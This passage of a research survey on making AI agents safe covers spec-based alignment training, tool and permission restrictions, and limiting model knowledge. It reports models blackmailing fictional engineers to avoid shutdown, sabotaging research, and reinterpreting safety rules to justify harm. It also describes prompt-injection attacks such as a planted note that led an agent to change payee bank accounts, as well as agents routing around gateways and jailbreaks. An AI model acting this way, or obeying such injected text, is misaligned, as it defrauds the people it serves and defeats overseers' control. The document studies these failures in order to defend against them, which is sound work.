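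Without the new training, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took the harmful option in 68 percent of runs. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut this to 5 percent. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54 to 7 percent. Li and colleagues also tested fine-tuning alone on examples that included written reasoning about the spec, a method based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment. With that method, the rates were 48 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and 14 percent for Qwen3-32B.

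Midtraining let the researchers reach similar results with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data. But when they trained Qwen3 on many examples with written reasoning, its misbehavior fell almost to zero with or without midtraining, so the test was too easy to show a difference between the two methods. The advantage of midtraining is therefore clearest when a developer has few examples, which is likely for hazards that are rare or only recently discovered.

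### Bare rules, rules with reasons, and more rules

Li and colleagues then used the method to compare three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated each rule and what it required, without explanation. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. One model was trained on each spec, all with the same amount of training, so text length and amount of data could not explain a difference in results between the second and third models.

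Reasons and a more complete list each reduced harmful behavior compared with the bare rules. Supporters of generalist agents had predicted that reasons would help, on the view that a model can work out the right behavior from the purpose of a rule, while supporters of hazard lists expected a more complete list to help because they attribute failures to cases that no rule mentions.

The two additions differed more in how the models reasoned. Training on the bare rules had led models to reinterpret their own safety policy to justify harmful acts, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. In one example from The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a model described its own deletion as an irreversible action that one of its rules was meant to prevent. An invoice agent might similarly cite a rule against late payments to justify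 skipping a manager's approval.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

In the older model, adding reasons removed most of the misuse, while adding subrules removed less than half. This is probably because each subrule settles one more case but also adds text that the model can reinterpret, whereas a stated purpose makes a self-serving interpretation harder to justify. For example, if the stated purpose of the rule on irreversible actions is to protect people and their data, it is hard to justify applying the rule to the model's own deletion. In Qwen3, misuse was already rare, so choosing between reasons and subrules mattered much less.

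These results support the claim that unexplained rules can teach a model something unintended. They don't show that judgment works without rules, because the spec with reasons kept all five rules. They also don't show that a firm could get the same benefit by adding a sentence of explanation to each line of its prompt, because Li and colleagues put the reasons into training, across many documents, before the model saw any examples.

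They also compared concrete guidance with general principles. According to The Decoder, concrete guidance did better than instructions such as to behave like an ethical human. Kundu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single general principle nearly matched a detailed set. But they scored a chatbot's statements, whereas the email agent had to give up its own position to avoid doing harm. Their principle also worked only in a model five times the size of the Qwen models. The two studies cannot establish whether a general principle is enough for saying the right thing but too weak for doing it under pressure, or whether it simply needs a larger model.

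### Showing good behavior and explaining it

Three days after Li and colleagues published their results, Anthropic reported related experiments on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. They traced the problem mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. This training had worked while people mostly used the models for chat, but it did not carry over when a model had tools and a goal to pursue.

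They think that in that unfamiliar setting, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned AIs in stories behave. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have attached partly to the character called Claude, so it had less effect when the model played a different character.

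The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the tests. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only those in which it declined. Training on them reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

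The researchers then generated new answers by giving the assistant an additional instruction, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still declined in every transcript, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3 percent. With a larger set of about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), the rate fell to about 1 percent.

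A much smaller dataset did as well. It consists of 3 million tokens of conversation in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to relax a rule requiring human approval for any automated defense that could affect more than 10 percent of the network. The rule was adopted after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the delay it causes. Claude declines to name a new threshold. It asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of the earlier failure, and suggests letting software take minor, reversible measures immediately while people approve the serious ones.

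Nothing in that exchange resembles an AI blackmailing an engineer, and Claude has no tools in it. Training on the advice set still produced the same reduction as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, using about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior.

Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A developer that trains against each failure it has caught is in effect writing a hazard list in the form of examples, with the usual gaps. This training also makes the test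 less reliable, because a low score may mean only that the model has learned those scenarios.

The advice format was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the set, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, misbehavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent, close to its starting rate. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so better reasons may not explain the whole gain.

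Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats gave a smaller improvement, even though the model did not need the tools. The researchers concluded that teaching principles and showing good behavior work best together, and that variety in the training also matters. They did not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

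### Where the lessons failed to carry over

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested midtraining under less favorable conditions. It used an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a seven-clause charter that shares the work fairly and never mentions cost, or choose the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, a model can't have learned the charter in pretraining.

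In one experiment, the models read documents that covered all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples required applying only five. The models learned those five perfectly. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, made the correct choice 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a copy that had not read about the charter. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting, which used an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some rules made models follow the other rules less often than before.

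This result is discouraging for developers who hope to cover unusual hazards by describing them in a spec. The description helped, but after reading it, one model still broke the clauses that had no demonstrations about half the time, and the other broke them more than half the time. These clauses were bare procedural rules, such as how to rank crews that have waited equally long, which a model cannot easily derive from a broader value. Models might learn a rule with an obvious purpose better from a description alone.

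Another experiment used examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. A GLM model that had read about the charter then followed it 90 percent of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. A model trained to seek profit also lost much of its preference after the same treatment in reverse, so good motives were not unusually fragile.

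In conversation, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its rules would not have revealed the change. A firm that fine-tunes an agent on its clerks' past payments could have the same problem if a few of those payments skipped a required approval. Baines and colleagues caution that they ran most conditions only once, in a simple setting, and that the leading companies may have better methods than the public ones they copied.

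OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that made good choices, and another on documents about AIs that made bad ones. Both copies then learned to reason through math and coding problems. In tests of agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a copy trained on neither set. The documents contained stories about AI behavior and did not explain a spec, so the experiment did not test the method that Li and colleagues later proposed.

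The later stages of training may explain part of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions and included no safety training. Baines and colleagues also tried replacing fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning that rewarded choices on which the charter and the lowest price agreed. In a model that answered without reasoning first, the effect of having read about the charter fell from 34 percent to 8 percent. Principles may fade unless later training rewards them, although the three studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

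In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post on the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's judgment is based on experience and comes without a measured rate, but it matters because Anthropic relies on such training more openly than any other large developer. The post came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and is compatible with it, since Kutasov and colleagues had found that the most obvious kind of training barely spread beyond its own scenarios and that better kinds took a lot of trial and error to find.

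Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Li and colleagues could count cases of policy misuse only because their models wrote down their excuses, so the same fault would be harder to detect in a model that doesn't write them down. The fault seems to persist, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one cause of recent security incidents.

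The direct comparison of rules with reasons rests on two 32-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards. Both that comparison and the main results on Claude come from one family of misbehavior, in which a fictional company gives an AI a motive to harm someone. Models may act differently when they suspect that a scenario is invented. An invoice agent also usually faces a different problem. It has to notice a forged letter, and nobody is threatening to replace it. The break-even calculation needs the probability that a model's judgment catches such a hazard, but these experiments measured how often the model itself misbehaved.

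## Experiments that restrict an agent's tools

Even a well-trained model can fall for a forged invoice, so a firm may also want to restrict its agent's tools. Several researchers have measured how much protection these restrictions give and how much useful work they prevent. Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, so it is less informative about an agent's own mistakes. Prompt injection is convenient to study because the researchers plant the instruction themselves and know exactly what the agent would do if it obeyed.

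### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of these experiments use a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates an office with email, a calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. These four settings contain 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. Each setting also has a few attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which makes 629 pairs in total.

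In each pair, the attacker's instruction sits in material the agent must read for its task, such as the text of the bill. When the agent finishes, one program checks whether it did what the user wanted, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Both inspect the simulated world, for instance the list of bank transactions. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They also run the user tasks without any attack, so the benchmark can reveal when a defense stops attacks by preventing the agent from doing useful work.

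Every user task has a reference solution, a sequence of tool calls that completes it. The researchers used these solutions to help place attacks where an agent would come across them. The solutions also turned out to be useful as lists of the tools each task needs.

### Granting only the functions a task needs

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, ran AgentDojo's bank and Slack tasks with limits enforced by the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can access. The kernel, seL4, has only about 10,000 lines of code, and machine-checked proofs show that it enforces its access rules correctly in certain configurations. A program running on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability for that object, meaning an unforgeable reference with specific rights, so the program's set of capabilities is an allowlist.

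Alhindi put the agent in an isolated compartment and gave each function of the simulated bank or Slack its own channel. The agent held every channel in one version of the experiment and only those used by the task's reference solution in the other. The model saw descriptions of all the functions in both versions, so a deceived model could still attempt a forbidden call. Under attack, the model made 2,095 such calls, and the kernel refused them all. Alhindi ran each of the 249 pairs three times, for 747 runs per version.

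| Result | All functions granted | Only the task's functions granted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% (358 runs) | 7% (52 runs) |
| Tasks done without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 43% |

All 52 remaining attacks used only functions that the user's task required. About half paid the attacker through the bank's send-money function, which the agent had in order to pay a bill. They could do this because a capability for that function does not restrict who receives the money.

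The 7 percent figure is low partly because the agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that often failed to complete attacks. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with all functions available, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call they needed, but another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the attacker's instruction that time. To rule out such failures, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The restrictions then stopped 181 of 248 attacks, or 73 percent. A firm that cannot predict what its model will do should plan on the other 27 percent getting through.

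Even that figure is a best case, because the grants came from reference solutions. Whoever sets up a real agent has to grant functions before knowing its tasks and will probably grant more. An invoice agent needs its payment function for almost every task, so this restriction would stop very few fraudulent payments.

When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68 to 58 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.267). There were only 37 such tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of that size. A task could fail when the model tried to call a function it didn't need and the kernel blocked the call. Separate tests are needed to show whether models choose less powerful tools without being told to.

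Suppose the loss is real and one task in 1,000 contains an attack. For every 1,000 tasks, the restrictions prevent about 0.4 successful attacks and leave 100 more tasks unfinished. They are worthwhile if a successful attack does more harm than about 240 unfinished tasks. If a clerk can complete each unfinished task for €2, the attack would have to cost more than around €490, and a single fraudulent payment could easily exceed that. For an agent that only drafts replies to customers, the same restrictions might cost more than they save.

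Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply least privilege to each step of a task. Their system hides a risky tool from the model until the task needs it and a trusted source has authorized its use. An agent asked to summarize a message, for instance, never sees the tool for sending email. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system blocked every injected call to a hidden high-risk tool, and the agent could still complete tasks that needed authorization. The protection failed when outside text could forge the authorization. Iyer and Babu also say their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorization, or a call to the right tool with the wrong recipient.

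### When narrow agents work as a team

A firm can also divide a job among several agents so that none of them holds a dangerous combination of powers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for doing this. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
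- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, can see the whole inbox and can send messages. A spam email could instruct it to forward the inbox to a stranger. Removing any one of these three properties prevents the attack, for instance by restricting the assistant to trusted recipients. If a job needs all three, Meta wants the agent supervised by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

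Alhindi tested the rule on a team of five agents that pays supplier invoices. An email agent reads suppliers' messages, and an invoice agent gets the invoices from the email agent and compares them with orders and delivery records. An approval agent approves payments and a payment agent makes them, so neither can pay anyone alone. A coordinator assigns the work and maintains the bank's list of payees.

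Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two. The email agent reads untrusted text but has no private records and cannot act. The other four can see private data and change things, but none reads email. The team breaks the rule, though, because the agents pass text to one another. Text from an email can pass through the invoice agent to the coordinator, and through the invoice agent's notes in a shared ledger to the approval and payment agents. Alhindi found these routes before running the team, using a program that traced every path allowed by the specification the kernel enforces.

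The test used a message from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice and said that the supplier had moved to a new bank. A note addressed to any AI assistant added that the firm's owner had confirmed the new account by phone. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the supplier's account in the bank's list. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test because the approval agent had already approved each invoice with the old account. The next payment would have gone to the account now on the list.

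No agent exceeded its permissions. Maintaining the list of payees was the coordinator's job, and every message travelled along a link the designer had provided. Drexler's bounded services could fail in the same way. If text can flow freely among narrow agents, whoever controls that text may be able to use their combined powers.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier's name and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. The coordinator could still edit the list of payees, so the improvement came from restricting the team's information rather than its tools.

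The parser also discards text that a careful reader could use. The team would no longer see an administrator's honest letter about a supplier's bankruptcy, or the odd phrasing that reveals a forgery. The parser works only when a job needs a few fixed fields. A team that summarizes customers' complaints has to read them, and for any agent that such text can reach, Alhindi suggests removing either its access to private data or its power to act. The experiment covered one team and one malicious email, so 7 in 40 is not an estimate of how often such teams fail.

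A single agent can run into the same problem over time. If it may read confidential documents and may also send email, it can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that checks each action against what has already happened in the session and blocks prohibited combinations. The system also lets an agent that delegates work pass on only authority it already holds. Muruaga tested the checks by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results did not depend on whether the model could be tricked. Data theft on AgentDojo succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without the checks, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with them. The checks also lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in the other.

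Muruaga's guarantee covers only combinations that someone has listed. The list is a hazard list of pairs and longer sequences, and like other hazard lists, it can leave out dangerous cases. AgentDojo's simulated office has 24 tools, which can form 276 pairs. Grouping tools by type of action shortens the list, but a prohibition may then also block harmless combinations, such as reading a confidential file and later emailing a colleague about lunch.

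### Rules about the details of a call

Capabilities and lists of forbidden pairs would still let an agent pay the wrong person with a function it is allowed to use. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by checking a call's arguments, the details that the model fills in, such as the recipient and the amount. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule permits.

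In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email about this week's tasks. At first, the rules permit only a search for that email. In it, Alice requests a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user on Slack, so Progent adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the rules permit posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent then finishes the summary.

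A language model writes the first set of these rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once. Progent therefore combines the two designs, with a model's judgment producing an allowlist and ordinary code enforcing it.

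In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, the system automatically approved every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When the first set of rules was left unchanged, 2.5 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the rules and every proposed widening, no attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of changes needed their attention.

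A simpler defense, in which a model picks the tools for a task without considering their arguments, did worse than Progent on both safety and useful work. It could only allow a tool for every purpose or remove it. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved an attack tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. A false invoice from a registered supplier would be a similar attack. A rule that restricts recipients also needs a trustworthy source for the right recipient. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number comes from that file, which an attacker may have written.

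### Newer models and stronger attacks

Attack success rates on gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4o overstate how much restrictions can help a good current model. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 20 pairs from AgentDojo's bank. Neither model ever carried out the standard attack, even with no defense. Kodathala then added a gateway, a check on a separate computer, that permitted payments only to known payees. Attack success stayed at zero, but the share of legitimate tasks each model completed when there was no attack fell from 100 to 80 percent.

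The drop came from a single legitimate payment to a new payee, which the gateway blocked, so it is a poor estimate of what a firm would lose. The problem is still real, because every supplier is new at first. Someone has to add new suppliers to the list, and the attacker exploited exactly that step in Alhindi's invoice team.

When an attack was present, Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks, with or without the gateway. It may have stopped working once it noticed the planted instruction. If an agent does this, an attacker who can't steal from a firm could still delay the firm's payments by sending the agent a message. Gemini 3 Flash completed 60 percent of the tasks under attack without the gateway and 40 percent with it.

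The gateway blocked seven calls in these tests that would have served the attacker, including two password changes. Resistance to one standard attack doesn't carry over to every other kind. Kodathala gave 15 models eight scenarios adapted from recorded agent failures, and counted a model as failing a scenario if it attempted the dangerous call in any of five runs. Fable 5 refused in all eight, Claude Opus 4.8 in four, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in three. The gateway blocked every attempt. As Kodathala admits, this was guaranteed, because the gateway's policy denied those tools to anyone but the agent's owner. The result is still useful because it shows that the outcome no longer depended on which model the agent used.

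*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack's success rate can depend on how the hostile instruction reaches the model. Attacks with the same wording succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 8.8 percent of the time by AgentDojo's usual route and 74.6 percent by another. Most of the 13 models showed much smaller increases or none, and some were safer by the second route. A zero success rate for attacks on the usual test is therefore weak evidence that a firm can do without external limits.

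Some agents in use have also got around their external limits. In Kodathala's trials with two agent programs, when the programs' own file, web and command tools stayed on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

The standard attack is also fixed, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses against attacks that adapted to them. Many did much worse than against the fixed attack. A filter that had blocked every fixed attack on gpt-4o-mini let 28 percent of the adaptive ones through.

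Attacks also succeeded more often when users left more to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specified the action and all its details. In the second, the agent had to find some details itself, such as the amount of a bill. In the third, the action itself depended on something the agent would read, such as a to-do list on a web page. With no defense, the fixed attack succeeded against gpt-4o-mini in 87.5 percent of cases in the third group, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent in the other two.

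An instruction to "take care of the firm's money" specifies almost nothing. Narrow instructions may therefore protect an agent from injection even if its tools stay the same. They also make the tools easier to restrict, since nobody can tell from a vague request which calls to permit.

Progent and two other systems that restrict actions, DRIFT and ROPE, were exceptions to this pattern. Attack success stayed at or below 11 percent in all three groups, even when the attacks adapted. On many of the most open tasks, Progent and DRIFT granted only read-only tools, so an injected instruction could not change anything. The same limit would presumably block a payment that the user's own to-do list called for. Progent and ROPE reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 points, but DRIFT reduced it by 18 points with gpt-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

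### Who writes the list

Alhindi took the list of permitted functions from an answer key, and Progent gets its rules from a model. Many products instead ask users to set their own permissions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no professional background in software to see how well this works.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant as it handled one day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other 7 were overreaches, meaning scope violations that involved no attacker. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

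Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed 8 and referred the other 10, including all the overreaches, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

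| Way of giving permission | Participants | Overreaches blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model reviews first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked 97 of 245 overreaches. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve every action. The gap from the group with a model reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent on the rules.

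Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later. During the day, these rules sent 199 overreaches to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had manually approved about 90 percent of the overreaches that went ahead. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaches without further effort from participants, but also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

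The participants' clearest missed opportunity was to bar the assistant from private information. Both of its attempts to access such information were overreaches, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 17 later let the assistant read private messages and 15 let it read recent bank transactions. When they chose the rule, they could not have known that no task would need such access, but each later request described exactly what the assistant wanted to do.

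Some approvals were probably not mistakes. All 31 participants who received the request let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is harder to defend, but 17 of 29 participants approved it. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule made the assistant request approval for an overreach that the participant had said, before the simulation, it should never carry out. Participants approved 24 of these requests.

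The experiment can't establish why people who wrote rules approved so much. Participants who had chosen "never" for a kind of action received no requests for it, so those who did answer such requests may have been more permissive. The four categories were also broad, and no real money or messages were at stake. Yan recruited extra participants for this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't reflect how much the assistant did that it shouldn't have.

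In Progent's tests, by contrast, human review reduced successful attacks to zero. It is probably easier to block an injected instruction to email a stranger than to turn down an assistant that offers $12 travel insurance during a trip. The invoice agent's rule that a manager must approve payments over €10,000 is also an "ask" rule, and how well it protects the firm depends on how carefully the manager examines each request. The finance department knows more about its agent's work than Yan's participants knew about the day ahead, so it can safely use "never" more often. If paying invoices never requires changing a supplier's bank details, the department can withhold that power altogether, so a persuasive email can't lead the agent to ask a busy manager to approve such a change.

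## Experiments that limit what a model knows

Withholding a tool from an agent limits what the agent can do, but its model still knows what it learned in training. The invoice agent's model can probably discuss viruses, poetry and the weak points of computer networks. It needs none of this to pay bills, so a developer might prefer a model that knows only its job. Researchers have tried to limit a model's knowledge at different stages.

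| Method | What the developer changes | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information at run time | The material the harness shows the model | It never sees the clerk's mailbox |
| Scoping | How the system responds to other subjects | It declines questions about viruses |
| Unlearning | The finished model's parameters | It loses what it knew about viruses |
| Data filtering | The text used in pretraining | It never learns about viruses |
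| Modular pretraining | Where in the model the knowledge is stored | The developer switches off its virus module |

Withholding information at run time needs no training. The parser in Alhindi's invoice team did this by discarding everything in an email except a few fields. This method keeps particular facts from an agent but does not change the model's general knowledge, which the other methods try to limit.

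### Training a model to decline other subjects

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, trained models to do a few permitted kinds of task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and to answer "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The models also had to refuse kinds of request that were missing from their training. An instruction in the prompt was not enough. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the examples of requests to refuse were varied, but circuit breaking did better when they were not. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests so that it cannot produce a sensible answer.

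Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, in a project advised by Apart Lab Studio, tried to restrict two small Llama 3.2 models to exam questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They compared fine-tuning with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to classify questions as in or out of scope. When the probe rejected a question, they scored it as a wrong answer.

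| Version | STEM, 3B model | Humanities, 3B model | STEM, 1B model | Humanities, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.7% | 67.0% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 50.3% | 65.8% | 37.0% | 45.1% |
| With probe | 43.5% | 0.6% | 20.1% | 0.7% |

Fine-tuning barely reduced the models' ability to answer humanities questions, while the probe blocked almost all of them. With the probe, the larger model also lost about one in seven of its correct STEM answers, and the smaller model lost nearly half. A firm using such a probe would see these losses as false refusals. Its invoice agent might reject a letter about a supplier's bankruptcy because the letter reads more like law than accounting.

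The probe doesn't remove any knowledge, so anyone who can run the model without the probe gets the full model. This matters little if the firm controls the software, but a great deal if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses some of what it knows. Developers usually start from a list of harmful examples but, as with a hazard list, attackers can ask for something the list left out. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) instead lists only what the model should keep.

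They had a model generate varied text, then trained it to treat every possible next word in that text as equally likely. At the same time, they trained it on medical questions and answers. If the model's predictions on a new question were close to random, the system returned a fixed refusal. They tested the system with harmful questions and with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B on one set of harmful questions and one set of jailbreaks.

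| Version | Medical exam score | Harmful questions that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| Trained on medicine only | 45.0% | 9.0% | 60.3% |
| Trained on medicine, with 40,000 harmful examples unlearned | 47.0% | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Trained on medicine, with everything else unlearned | 44.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Unlearning the harmful examples stopped the plain questions but let a quarter of the jailbreaks through, because rewording made the questions less like the examples the model had unlearned. The version that kept only medicine still refused the reworded questions, since they were no more like medical questions than before. But it also lost harmless abilities, and its score on a set of grade-school math problems fell from 18.5 percent to zero. An allowlist of payments similarly stops harmful payments that a hazard list would miss,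 but it also blocks harmless payments that aren't on it.

Sasaki and colleagues found that the model represented the harmful questions as very different from medical ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about harmful requests within medicine, such as how to poison someone without detection. Fraud would pose the same problem for an invoice agent, because it is closely related to the invoicing knowledge the agent has to keep.

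The protection also weakened with further training. After the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on just 400 examples of general instructions, about 40 percent of attacks succeeded. They conclude that the method suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them, and recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterward. A firm that keeps training its agent on new invoices could undo the protection by accident.

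### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A model can't recover knowledge it never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well leaving out dangerous knowledge works by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A less strict filter used a second model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

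The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options side by side. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

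O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a very large amount of fine-tuning, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtered models still answered questions well when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing each answer, so an agent with a web browser could look up much of what its developer had filtered out. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the supplied text, but no defense withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

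Filtering also seems to work for only some kinds of hazard. When earlier researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, such as laboratory techniques, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, because these require no special knowledge. A model may even need to have read about bad behavior to avoid it.

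### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Some users have good reasons to ask about viruses, and a developer that relies on filtering would have to train a separate model for them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get several such models from one training run. They present this as applying least privilege to a model's abilities.

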